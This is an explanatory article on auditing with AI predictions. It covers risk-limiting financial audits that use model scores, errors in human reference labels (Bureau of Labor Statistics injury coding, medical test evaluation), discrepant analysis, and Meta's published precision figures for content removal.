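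*m*\* = Σ π(*i*) *f*(*i*).

The auditor chooses an accuracy ε and a tolerance δ. A risk-limiting financial audit must produce an interval no wider than ε that contains *m*\* with probability at least 1 − δ. With both set at 5%, an auditor might report that between 4% and 9% of the money is misstated, using a procedure that has at most a 5% chance of producing an interval that misses *m*\*.

The AI model processes the receipts, scanned documents and databases, and gives each transaction a score *S*(*i*), its prediction of *f*(*i*). Because the model was trained on data from other companies or earlier years, nobody knows how accurate it will be on the new file. The audit therefore has to save work when the scores are accurate and remain valid even when they are not.

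### One error, reweighted

Suppose five invoices of €100,000 make up half of the company's €1 million, and 1,000 invoices of €500 make up the other half. If the auditor drew 50 invoices at random, with each equally likely to be chosen, the sample would miss all five large ones about 77% of the time. An auditor who wanted certainty and started with the largest invoices would have to check 905 of the 1,005 before the unchecked invoices made up only 5% of the money.

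The model flags one large invoice and 200 small ones with a score of 0.6, and gives all the others 0.1. The auditor sets each invoice's chance of selection, *q*(*i*), in proportion to its value times its score, so a flagged invoice is six times as likely to come up as an unflagged one of the same value. To undo this, the auditor multiplies the misstated fraction by an importance weight, which is the invoice's share of the money divided by its chance of selection:

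*Z* = *f*(*i*) × π(*i*) / *q*(*i*).

Suppose the first draw is a flagged invoice recorded at €500, but the delivery note and bank statement support only €300. The invoice accounts for 0.05% of the money and had a 0.15% chance of being selected, so its weight is one third. Its misstated fraction is 0.4, so *Z* is 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.133. The estimate from this single draw is that 13.3% of the money, or about €133,000, is misstated.

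One draw is a poor estimate, but the average over all possible draws is exactly right. Here is what the auditor would find by checking everything:

| Invoices | Misstated fraction of each | Chance that the first draw is one of these | Weight | *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 large, flagged | 30% | 30% | 1/3 | 10% |
| 4 large, unflagged | 0 | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| 100 small, flagged | 40% | 15% | 1/3 | 13.3% |
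| 100 small, flagged | 0 | 15% | 1/3 | 0 |
| 50 small, unflagged | 40% | 1.25% | 2 | 80% |
| 750 small, unflagged | 0 | 18.75% | 2 | 0 |

The errors total €60,000, or 6% of the money. Multiplying each *Z* by its chance and adding the results gives 3% + 2% + 1%, which is also 6%. Without the weights, the average would be 15.5%, because the model's scores make suspicious invoices more likely to be drawn. The weights work for any set of chances as long as no invoice has a chance of zero, because *q*(*i*) cancels when the auditor multiplies *Z* by its chance. If the auditor ignores the scores and draws by value alone, every weight is 1 and the method is ordinary monetary-unit sampling.

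The auditor draws invoices without replacement. After each draw, the auditor knows the exact errors in the invoices checked so far, recalculates the probability of drawing each remaining invoice, and only has to estimate the errors in those remaining invoices.

### An interval that survives repeated looks

In an election audit, one imaginary bettor bets on the reported winner. Shekhar and colleagues use a separate bettor for every possible value *m* of the misstated share, each starting with $1 and betting that *m* is wrong. Each draw multiplies the stake by

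1 + λ(*Z* − μ),

where μ is the share of misstatement that would still be undiscovered if *m* were right, and λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor chooses before the draw. A positive λ is a bet that the true share is higher than *m*, and a negative one is a bet that it is lower.

The bettor who bets against the true value cannot expect a profit, because *Z* averages μ. As in an election audit, that bettor therefore has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ dollars. The auditor rules out every value whose bettor reaches that amount, and the remaining values form the interval.

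The intervals computed after each draw form a confidence sequence. The probability that all of them contain the true share is at least 95%. The auditor can therefore check the interval after each invoice and stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

Arithmetic narrows the interval further. Once the auditor has checked the five large invoices and found €30,000 of errors, the misstated share must be at least 3%, and it can't be more than 53% even if every small invoice is worthless. These limits help most when a few transactions account for much of the money.

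An auditor can use the same intervals to test a company's claim that no more than 5% of its money is misstated. The auditor can confirm the claim, with a risk limit of δ, once the whole interval lies below 5%. An appendix to the paper describes a test that stops early only when the whole interval lies above the claimed limit. An auditor following that rule would have to check every invoice of an honest company, so the first rule is the right one for confirming a claim.

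### What bad predictions cost

This guarantee holds even if the scores are inaccurate, as long as the auditor knows each invoice's chance of selection and fixes the bets before seeing the result. Inaccurate scores make *Z* vary more from draw to draw, so the interval takes longer to narrow.

In the example, the variance of *Z* (its average squared distance from 6%) is 0.0174 when the auditor draws invoices by value alone. Using the model's scores to direct the draw reduces it by 42%, to 0.0101. If the model flagged the wrong invoices and all €60,000 of errors lay in unflagged ones, the average of *Z* would still be 6%, but the variance would be 0.0384, more than twice as high as without a model.

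Very low scores cause more trouble because they create very large weights. To rule out a high misstated share, a bettor has to bet that the draws will show few errors, while keeping the bet small enough that the worst possible draw can't wipe out the stake. Suppose every invoice drawn is correct. Ignoring the small effect of removing checked invoices, an auditor who draws by value alone can rule out a misstated share of 5% after 59 draws. If weights can reach 2, as in the example, the auditor needs 119 draws. If a single low score allowed a weight of 20, the auditor would need about 1,200, more than the number of invoices in the file.

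Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to guide sampling only when the auditor knows how inaccurate they can be. If the scores were perfect, *Z* would equal the misstated share on every draw, but an auditor with a new client cannot know that the scores are even close to correct.

### Using the scores after the draw

For scores of unknown quality, the paper has a safer use. The auditor draws by value alone and then treats the score as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that can cancel out some of the luck in a sample. The model has scored the whole file, so the auditor knows that the average score, weighted by value, is 0.2. If a flagged invoice comes up, its score of 0.6 means that the draw was more suspicious than average, and it probably shows more error than a typical euro would. The auditor corrects for this by replacing *Z* with

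*Z* + β(*S* − average *S*).

In the example, the best value of β is −0.475, so each flagged draw lowers the estimate by 0.19 and each unflagged draw raises it by 0.0475. Flagged invoices hold a fifth of the money, so these corrections average zero and the estimate is still right on average. The variance falls by 52%, compared with 42% from steering.

The auditor doesn't know the best β in advance, but can estimate it from the earlier draws. If the scores are unrelated to the errors, β moves towards zero and the audit goes back to ordinary sampling by value. Shekhar and colleagues prove that the confidence sequence is valid for any scores, so a company that supplied the scores itself could make them useless but could not use them to make the interval invalid.

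### Experiments with invented errors

The paper's 2023 experiments used simulated errors. In the first set, some transactions were on average 10 to 1,000 times as large as the others. Either the large or the small ones had 40% to 50% of their value misstated, while the rest were nearly correct. With ε and δ both at 5%, and 500 runs of each audit, drawing transactions by value needed far fewer checks than drawing them with equal chances. The equal-chance audit had to check every transaction unless it also used the arithmetic limits.

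Using the scores to choose which transactions to audit reduced the work further when every score was within 10% of the true fraction. To test control variates, Shekhar and colleagues used files of 200 transactions, 40 of them large, and created scores by mixing the true fractions with random noise. Control variates greatly reduced the work when the true fraction made up 90% of the score, and helped less as the share of noise grew.

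They also used 21,616 house sales from King County, in the US state of Washington, with the sale prices as recorded values. They again invented the errors, this time by giving a tenth of the sales arbitrary misstated fractions, training a model on these, and treating its predictions for the other sales as the truth. Scores from simpler models had correlations of about 0.71 and 0.82 with this "truth". In audits of 250 transactions, drawing transactions by value again worked far better than giving each an equal chance, and control variates helped more when the correlation was higher.

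These results confirm that the method behaves as the theory predicts, but they are little guide to how much work it would save an accounting firm. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers helped to fund the research, but the paper reports no trial on real audited accounts. In the housing test, one model had to predict errors that another model had produced, and real mistakes and frauds may be much harder to predict.

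### From amounts to labels

Later work applies the method to labels and text. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) builds confidence sequences from an automatic score for every case and human checks on some of them. It estimates the average score and the average correction separately, then adds them. The decision to check a case can depend on its score, as long as the probability of a check is known and never falls below a minimum.

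*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to category labels. Its main data are 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, of the kind used to calculate conservation payments to landowners. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected the labels. Some errors affect the score much more than others, because mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species, while confusing two common antelopes may change it very little.

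ATLAS learns from the checks as it goes. It groups the records by submitted label and camera station, predicts how experts would judge the records in each group, and uses the predictions both to choose the next record and to reduce the variance of the estimate. When the goal is to estimate the overall error rate, it concentrates on large groups whose predicted error rate is near 50%, because further checks add little information about a group whose labels are almost certainly all right or all wrong. It also picks some records without using the predictions, so that every group keeps some chance of being checked.

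Lin and colleagues compared ATLAS with the 2023 methods, using the earlier paper's own code. To estimate the error rate in the Kenyan labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence, the typical (median) audit needed these numbers of checks:

| Method | Checks |
|---|---|
| ATLAS, steering by its predictions | 603 |
| ATLAS, drawing with equal chances | 814 |
| Shekhar and colleagues, control variates | 2,016 |
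| Shekhar and colleagues, steering by predicted errors | more than 5,000 |

Steering accounts for only the last part of the improvement, from 814 to 603. The 2023 version came with a warning about scores of unknown accuracy, which fits its poor result for steering. On one of the other three datasets, a collection of text labels, the older control-variate method had a lower median than ATLAS, at 233 checks against 281. But about a quarter of its audits there failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, while every ATLAS audit reached it.

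Lin and colleagues also tested a version without the guarantee, which relies instead on a statistical model of the errors. It estimated the diversity score to within 5% after a median of 250 checks. Its interval contained the true score when the audit stopped in 96 of 100 runs, but throughout the audit in only 71, so an auditor who stopped at another point could not rely on the stated 95.5%.

### Views, severity and judgement

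In a moderation audit, views are the closest equivalent to money. A scam that a million people saw matters more than one that ten people saw, and the platform knows the view count before anyone reviews the post. The auditor would have to freeze the counts along with the labels, since views keep accumulating. The auditor would also have to check the counts separately, because a reviewer can't tell from a post how many people saw it.

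An audit that samples posts in proportion to their views can't select a post with no views, just as one that samples invoices in proportion to their recorded value can't select an invoice recorded at zero. A harmless post that the classifier removes on upload has no views, so the audit could miss most wrongful removals. The auditor would need a separate sample of removed posts to find them.

By contrast, nobody knows how severe a post is until someone has read it, so severity can determine the chance of selection only through a prediction. But it can directly determine how much an error counts. ATLAS allows this by giving each combination of submitted and correct label a fixed penalty between 0 and 1. Missing a scam that empties bank accounts might carry a penalty of 1, and missing ordinary spam 0.1. Someone has to choose these penalties before the audit, and there is no record of harm to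 take them from.

AI predictions would help auditors find missed scams quickly, but would be less help in showing that few remain. In the earlier example of a million posts, the classifier left up 972,000, including 6,000 scams. Suppose a second model flags 20,000 of these posts, including 4,000 of the missed scams. A sample of 150 flagged posts would contain about 30 scams. The other 952,000 posts would still contain 2,000 scams, and even if an auditor sampled 150 of them and found none, the 95% upper bound for that group would be about 2%, or 19,000 scams. To get a tighter bound, auditors would have to read more of the unflagged posts.

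The larger difference from accounting is how an auditor settles each item. A financial auditor can often use contracts, delivery notes and bank records to work out what an invoice should have contained. Some financial questions need judgement, such as whether a payment belongs to this year's sales or next year's, and financial auditors disagree too. *The devil in the details* (Apelblat, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors found an error level of 3.8% in EU spending for 2025, against a threshold of 2%, and that ineligible costs, projects and recipients were among the most common errors. The court and the European Commission have long disagreed about how to estimate the rate. According to The Brussels Times' *European Commission and EU auditors talk past each other about annual audit*, the Commission does not trust a figure extrapolated from around 800 transactions and prefers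 its own, based on hundreds of thousands of checks.

An invoice usually comes with evidence independent of the auditor's judgment, while a content reviewer may have only the post and the rule. Shekhar and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both treat the human answer as the truth, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation. Importance weights make a reviewer's individual mistakes more disruptive. For example, wrongly calling an unflagged item with a weight of 2 an error counts six times as much as the same mistake on a flagged item with a weight of one third. The weights keep such mistakes from counting too much on average, but they cannot remove the mistakes.

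## Injury records and the errors of human coders

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has unusually detailed evidence of how often trained people choose the wrong label. Its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses (SOII) asks employers to describe injuries at work, and each description has to be assigned a set of codes. When the Bureau considered using software to assign them, it gathered reliable answers to test the software against and found that its own staff made more mistakes than the software did.

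### How software took over the coding

*Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives the example of a nurse who strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped while getting into a wheelchair. The Bureau records the nurse's occupation, the nature of the injury (a strain), the part of the body (the lower back), the event (overexertion in catching), the source (the patient) and any secondary source. In 2017 it was collecting about 300,000 of these descriptions a year.

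*Note to Reviewer* (Kaplan, 2021), a Bureau research proposal, reports that coders choose from thousands of codes under complicated rules and often have to call the employer for missing details. *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024) adds that the work took a lot of time and that people in different regions did not code consistently.

The software learns from cases that staff have already coded. Nextgov's *How the Bureau of Labor Statistics is Ditching Hand-coding Data* (2019) reports that Measure, an economist at the Bureau, and his team trained the first systems in a few weeks with open-source tools. For each new case, the software estimates the probability of every possible code. The Bureau can automatically accept the most likely code if its probability is above a threshold, and leave the other cases to staff. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*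 explains how the Bureau sets the threshold. It tries each level, combining the software's codes above it with human codes below it, and picks the level whose combination best matches the experts' answers. Measure also recommends holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the software.

In 2014 the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and none of the others. By 2019 it assigned between 71% and 94% of each type of code. These shares dipped in 2020, recovered, and fell again for some types in 2023, the latest survey year in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. That year the software assigned 89% of occupation codes, 84% of sources, 82% of body parts, 81% of events, 79% of secondary sources and 72% of injury natures. The Department of Labor still lists the software as in use, with staff concentrating on complex or uncertain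 cases.

### A thousand cases, coded again

To test the software, the Bureau drew a random sample of 1,000 cases from 2011, when people still did all the coding. It hid the original codes and sent each case to three experts in different regions, who coded it without discussing it. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. They left two cases out of the occupation results because one of these experts decided that neither could be given a reliable occupation code.

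This is close to a comparison audit, with a random sample, blind reviewers and adjudication. The main difference is that the Bureau was testing its own software, and no outsider drew the sample or held the records. The software learned from about 1.3 million other cases. Measure reported these accuracy figures in 2017:

| Type of code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
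| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | none | 85.0% |

The method in use at the time was logistic regression, which adds up weights for words and phrases. The staff figures cover the whole manual process, including automatic consistency checks and state and national reviews, and nearly half of the event codes were still wrong after these steps.

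The software's scores are out of date. According to Oh, the Bureau used neural networks of the 2017 type from 2018 to 2020, and in 2021 moved to a transformer, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. But the staff error rates still show what could have gone wrong if the Bureau had skipped the expert recoding and compared the software with the original codes. For the nature of the injury, staff were wrong in 19.6% of cases and the neural network in 8.9%. In at least 10.7% of cases, therefore, the staff were wrong and the network was right. These would all have counted as discrepancies, so the discrepancy rate would have been higher than the network's error rate.

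The experts also made mistakes. On average, any two of them agreed only 70.4% of the time. When two experts choose different codes, at least one is wrong, so the experts' average error rate must have been at least 14.8%. Measure gives the example of the job title "firefighter/paramedic", which fits two occupation codes. The national office's decisions gave the Bureau a much better reference than the original codes, but they could not add information the employer had left out.

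### What a wrong reference does to the count

The effect of reference errors is easiest to calculate when there are only two labels, such as violating and non-violating. If the classifier and the reviewers both mislabel a post, they have given it the same wrong label, so the audit records a match. It records a discrepancy only when exactly one of them is wrong.

Let *e* be the classifier's error rate, *r* the reviewers' error rate, and *c* the share of posts on which both are wrong. The classifier alone is wrong on *e* − *c* of the posts, and the reviewers alone are wrong on *r* − *c*. Adding these gives the discrepancy rate:

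*d* = *e* + *r* − 2*c*.

The audit measures *d*, and the auditor may have an estimate of *r*, but that leaves two unknowns in one equation. One way out is to assume that the errors are independent, meaning that the classifier is no more likely to be wrong on the posts that the reviewers get wrong. Then *c* = *e* × *r*, and rearranging gives

*e* = (*d* − *r*) / (1 − 2*r*).

With a discrepancy rate of 5% and reviewers who are wrong 3% of the time, the classifier's error rate is 0.02/0.94, or about 2.1%. (Reviewers may also miss violations more often than they flag harmless posts, and the Rogan-Gladen correction, a standard adjustment to estimates of prevalence, allows for that.)

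Without independence, the answer could be very different. Among 1,000 posts there would be 50 discrepancies and 30 reviewer errors. If none of the reviewers' errors were shared, they would account for 30 of the discrepancies, and the classifier would be wrong on the other 20 posts, or 2%. If all of them were shared, the classifier would be responsible for all 50 discrepancies as well as 30 errors hidden among the matches, making 80 errors, or 8%. In general,

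|*d* − *r*| ≤ *e* ≤ *d* + *r*.

These limits also apply to systems with more than two labels, such as the injury codes. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to assess medical tests, describes a similar approach that reports upper and lower bounds instead of a single figure.

A company that claims an error rate of 2% could therefore be right, or its true rate could be four times as high. Checking more posts would make *d* more precise without narrowing this range. Suppose the auditor checked all million posts and found no discrepancies. Both limits would then equal *r*, so the classifier's error rate would be the same as the reviewers'. If that rate was 3%, the company's 2% claim would be false. The formula for independent errors would give an error rate of about −3%, which is impossible, so the errors could not be independent.

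To confirm the claim without assuming independence, the auditor has to add the reviewers' error rate to the bound on discrepancies. If the reviewers are wrong on 1% of posts, the bound on discrepancies has to be below 1%, which takes a sample of 300 posts with no discrepancies. If they are wrong on 2% or more, no sample is large enough.

Estimating *r* is also difficult. The auditor could have two reviewers label the same posts, but their disagreement rate gives only a minimum. If they differ on 4% of posts, their average error rate is at least 2%, and it could be much higher if they misread the rule in the same way.

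### Why people and machines make the same mistakes

Some items are hard for both human experts and language models. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where language models agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed.

This is enough to make the independence formula wrong, even if nobody copies anyone else. Suppose 10% of posts are hard, and the classifier and the reviewers each get 30% of those wrong, independently, and make no other mistakes. Each then has an error rate of 3%, but they are both wrong on 0.9% of all posts, ten times as many as the formula assumes. The discrepancy rate is 4.2%, from which the formula gives the classifier an error rate of 1.3%, less than half the true figure.

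Classifiers also learn from human labels. The injury software was more accurate than the staff it learned from, probably because one coder's mistake has little effect among a million examples. But if most coders made the same mistake, the software would learn it as the correct answer.

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much the choice of reference labels can affect measured accuracy when a model was trained on labels from the same source. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to check 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a classifier trained on labels from a public archive. Judged by the archive's labels, the classifier's help raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels, and judged 23 of the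 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy by their grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Students who followed the classifier may have received credit for repeating the archive's errors. But the three graders often disagreed before they discussed the cases, and they may have been stricter than the people who labelled the archive. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the result depended on which labels were used as the reference than that the graders' labels were correct.

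Adding reviewers and taking a majority vote removes individual slips but not the mistakes that most reviewers share. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when positive cases are rare, the resulting biases in individual labels persist after the labels are combined. Results improved when labellers gave probabilities and the researchers recalibrated these using items with known answers. An auditor could similarly mix posts with well-established labels into the reviewers' queue.

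Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found a similar problem in education research. Three trained people and five language models labelled teachers' messages to an AI system, using a list of 72 codes. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap averaged 0.52 between two people's codes and 0.30 between a person's and a model's. A researcher who used the human codes as the reference would have concluded that the models were worse. But an expert who compared pairs of codings without knowing their source preferred the human and model versions about equally often. For several codes, the expert rejected the interpretation that the human coders shared. This was one person's judgment, and another expert might have agreed with the coders more often.

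### Reviewers who have seen the machine's answer

An auditor can also create shared errors by showing reviewers the machine's label. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues described earlier, crowdworkers who saw Llama's tags moved towards them, much as others had moved towards GPT-4's. Llama's F1 score was 0.44 against the tags of workers who had not seen its suggestions and 0.79 against the tags of those who had.

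The workers also agreed more often when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Without suggestions, the five workers unanimously chose only 8% of GPT-4's tags, compared with 38% when the tags were already highlighted. Many researchers treat agreement between labellers as a sign of reliable labels, but here much of it came from the suggestions.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) examined which machine errors get past reviewers. In the study, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of companies' greenhouse-gas emissions. The researchers had planted the errors themselves. Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A bonus for the most accurate reviewers made no clear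 difference, and people with a favourable view of AI let more errors through.

Every participant saw suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how many errors people would have made without them. The 31% is still a reason for concern in content moderation, where finding a mistake usually depends on understanding a rule. If reviewers caught only 31% of a classifier's errors and made none of their own, a true error rate of 5% would produce a discrepancy rate of about 1.6%.

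The Bureau of Labor Statistics considered this risk before showing its coders the software's suggestions. Kaplan proposed an experiment in which online workers would match invented injury reports to job titles. Some would see suggested codes before choosing, some would see them after choosing and could then change their answers, and a control group would see none. Kaplan also proposed testing whether people accept suggestions less critically when they believe the computer is highly accurate.

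### Rechecking only the discrepancies

When reviewers and a classifier disagree, a company will naturally want an expert to decide who was right. If the expert reviews only these disagreements, the classifier's final error count will be too low, even though it seems fair to remove the ones where the reviewer made the mistake.

Suppose the classifier and the reviewers each mislabel 50 of 1,000 posts, and 30 of those posts are the same:

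| | Reviewers right | Reviewers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 930 | 20 |
| Classifier wrong | 20 | 30 |

The audit finds 40 discrepancies. An expert who makes no mistakes examines them, finds that the classifier was wrong on 20, and reports an error rate of 2%. The true rate is 5%, because the other 30 errors are among the 960 matches, which the expert never read. The original discrepancy rate of 4% was closer to the true rate than the expert's 2%.

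In terms of the formula, adjudication finds *e* − *c*, which is too low by *c*, the share of errors that the classifier and the reviewers have in common. Rereading the discrepancies can remove errors from the classifier's count but can't add any, because the uncounted errors are among the matches.

Medical researchers call this procedure discrepant analysis. They compare a new test with an imperfect older one, then use a third test only on the samples where the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that experts typically advise against it because it produces biased estimates. The US regulator, the FDA, held a meeting in 1998 on how to handle discrepant results and released draft guidance in 2003. According to The Gray Sheet's *IVD Study Designs Warrant Consultation With CDRH Staff*, the draft said the procedure alone was inadequate for reliably judging a new test against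 an imperfect standard.

Researchers still retest discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that the new test's agreement on positive samples improved to 95.3% after further tests on 62 discrepant results, although 34 of them remained unresolved. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* takes a safer approach, reporting the retest results without using them to change the main agreement figures.

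The choice of adjudicator can add further bias. *Agreement between gastrointestinal panel testing and standard microbiology methods for detecting pathogens* discusses four studies in which the third test, used to settle disagreements, relied on the same basic technique as the new test, copying genetic material until there is enough to detect. When only the new test had found a germ, the third test generally agreed with it, as the researchers had expected. When only the older methods had found a germ, the third test more often agreed with them, so the bias did not decide every case. A company that used a second language model to settle disputes between its classifier and human reviewers would risk a similar bias.

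Reference errors can also make a machine look worse than it is. SWE-bench Verified uses automated tests to judge AI models' solutions to real programming problems that people have checked. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Re-examining only the failed solutions could reveal these wrongful rejections and raise the models' scores, but it would miss wrong solutions that the tests had accepted.

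### Rechecking some of the matches

The remedy is to have the expert also examine a random sample of the matches. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* credits the idea to a 1998 proposal by Meier and shows how to calculate error rates and approximate confidence intervals from the results. The method does not require the two tests' errors to be independent.

In the example, the expert would examine all 40 discrepancies and, say, 320 of the 960 matches. The expert would find 20 classifier errors among the discrepancies and about ten more among the sampled matches. Since the sample is a third of the matches, each of those ten stands for three. The estimate is 20 + 30 = 50 errors, or 5%, which is correct.

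Checking only a sample of the matches adds uncertainty. Ten errors in 320 matches are compatible, at 95% confidence, with nearly 50 in all 960, so the classifier's error rate on these 1,000 posts could be as high as about 7%. If the expert read only 96 matches and found three errors, the estimate would still be 5%, but the upper bound would be close to 10%. An auditor can reduce this uncertainty by sampling more heavily from the matches that look doubtful and weighting the results, as with the suspicious invoices.

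The expert also shouldn't know which posts the reviewer and the classifier labelled the same way, because knowing this may make them read those posts less carefully. The auditor can prevent this by mixing matches with mismatches and hiding the earlier labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided the problem by having experts recode all 1,000 cases, whether or not the software's codes matched the original ones.

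### Estimating errors without a trusted reference

For some tasks, no adjudicator is reliable enough to establish the correct answer. Epidemiologists often face this problem, because many diseases have no perfect test. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* credits Hui and Walter with working out when researchers can estimate both the prevalence of a disease and the accuracy of several imperfect tests for it without knowing who has it.

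The method is to collect at least as many independent counts as there are unknowns. In a moderation audit, the classifier and the reviewers take the place of the two tests. One batch of posts gives four counts: posts that both label violating, posts that both label non-violating, and the two kinds of discrepancy. Only three are independent, because the four add up to the size of the batch. The five unknowns are the prevalence of violations and the recall and false positive rate of each of the classifier and the reviewers.

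A second batch with a different prevalence adds three independent counts but only one unknown, its prevalence. That makes six counts for six unknowns, so the auditor can solve for all of them. A third independent set of labels would also work, because a single batch would then give seven independent counts for seven unknowns.

*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists the three assumptions behind the version with two batches. Prevalence has to differ between the batches. The tests have to be equally accurate in both, which would be doubtful if one batch was in English and the other in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data. The tests also have to be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true status of an item is known, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's.

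In a moderation audit, hard posts, training on human labels and visible suggestions can all break the third assumption, which can severely distort the results. If the classifier and the reviewers agreed on every post in both batches, the Hui-Walter calculation would put both error rates at zero, although complete agreement shows only that the two rates are equal.

Researchers can relax the assumption by adding covariance terms, which allow two tests to be wrong together more often than chance would predict. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* grouped its four tests for a disease of sheep and goats into two pairs and added these terms for each pair. The tests in one pair both measured the same biological process, so their errors could not be assumed independent. But with two tests and two batches, allowing for shared errors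 on both violating and non-violating posts raises the unknowns to eight, while the independent counts stay at six. The auditor then has to supply the missing information as prior assumptions about how often the errors coincide. Having an expert examine a random sample of matches takes more work, but it measures the shared errors directly if the expert's judgments are reliable.

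## Meta's published precision figures for content removal

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes estimates of how often its content removals are correct. Its method resembles a comparison audit because people relabel a sample of the posts Meta has acted against. But Meta carries out every step itself, and outsiders see only the results and a short description of the method.

### How Meta estimates precision

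Meta explains how it calculates precision in *Precision* (2025), a page on its transparency site. The company samples content that it took action on for breaking its rules, and people label each item as violating or not. The share they label as violating is the estimated precision. At a precision of 91%, 900 of every 10,000 removals are mistakes.

Meta "may" have two people review an item, with a third breaking the tie if they disagree. This amounts to a majority vote of three. If each reviewer independently mislabelled 10% of items, the majority would be wrong on 2.8%. But if the first two reviewers misread a rule in the same way, they agree on the wrong label and the third never sees the item.

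Meta describes its uncertainty with a 95% range, such as 98% to 99%. (In its example, Meta calls these items "incorrectly identified", which must be a slip for "correctly".) The range accounts for sampling error but not for labelling mistakes. Meta acknowledges that its labellers make mistakes, but maintains that these typically don't affect the measurement.

To estimate how many posts it wrongly removes, Meta calculates precision separately for each type of violation. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that it does this because Facebook acts against hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter, but fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Meta multiplies each type's error rate by its number of removals and adds up the results. Where it has too few samples for a type, it uses the precision of a broader group, which could hide an unusually high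 error rate in a small category.

An overall average can hide low precision under a single policy. Suppose Facebook removed 392 million posts for spam at 92% precision, and 8 million for violence and incitement at 50% precision. Overall precision would still be about 91%. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives precision for all policies combined. For adult nudity, it lists prevalence, removals, appeals and restored posts, but not precision.

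The metric also combines decisions made by software with those made by human reviewers, so it measures the precision of Meta's whole operation, not the accuracy of the AI systems alone.

### The figures since 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced changes meant to allow more speech and reduce mistaken removals. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), published that August, reported that weekly enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Meta gave no starting level, so readers could not tell how many mistakes remained.

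Meta published its first precision figures in December. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. According to the report, about one in ten removals was wrong, but these mistakes affected less than one in 1,000 of all the posts people produced. The second figure sounds much better because Meta divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts. If people produced 300 billion posts that quarter, a rate below one in 1,000 could still mean nearly 300 million wrongful removals.

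Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a steady rate of mistakes in the fourth quarter of 2025, except during "a very brief period" when a bug more than doubled the number of false positives. Meta did not say how long that period lasted, but a short failure would barely change a quarterly average. If false positives doubled for three days in a 92-day quarter, precision would fall from 90% to about 82% on those days, but only to 89.7% for the quarter.

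Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the latest figures, with average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong had therefore fallen from nearly 13% to about 8%. Meta may have made fewer mistakes, but the figure would also have improved if easy cases such as spam had made up more of the removals.

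A platform can also raise its precision by removing only the most obvious violations. Social Media Today, a trade publication, argued that Meta's reduction in mistakes exposed more people to harmful posts that its systems could have caught. Settling that argument would require an estimate of recall, which the next section covers.

### Reviewer training and the prevalence figures

Meta's experience with prevalence gives some reason to doubt that labelling mistakes are usually unimportant. Meta defines prevalence as the percentage of content views that are of violating content, and estimates it by having people label samples. Changes in the labelling have repeatedly changed these estimates.

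In its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), Meta attributed a rise in measured violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training for its labellers, not to an increase in the content itself. A year later, measured nudity rose on Instagram, and Meta said there was "no actual increase in views". Several more prevalence figures rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to changes in its reviewers' training and workflow.

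Meta gave the same explanation for the fourth quarter, when the measured prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. This increase of about half is much larger than the width of either range. If Meta is right that only the labelling changed, and the new labels are better, the true figure for the earlier period was well above the published range.

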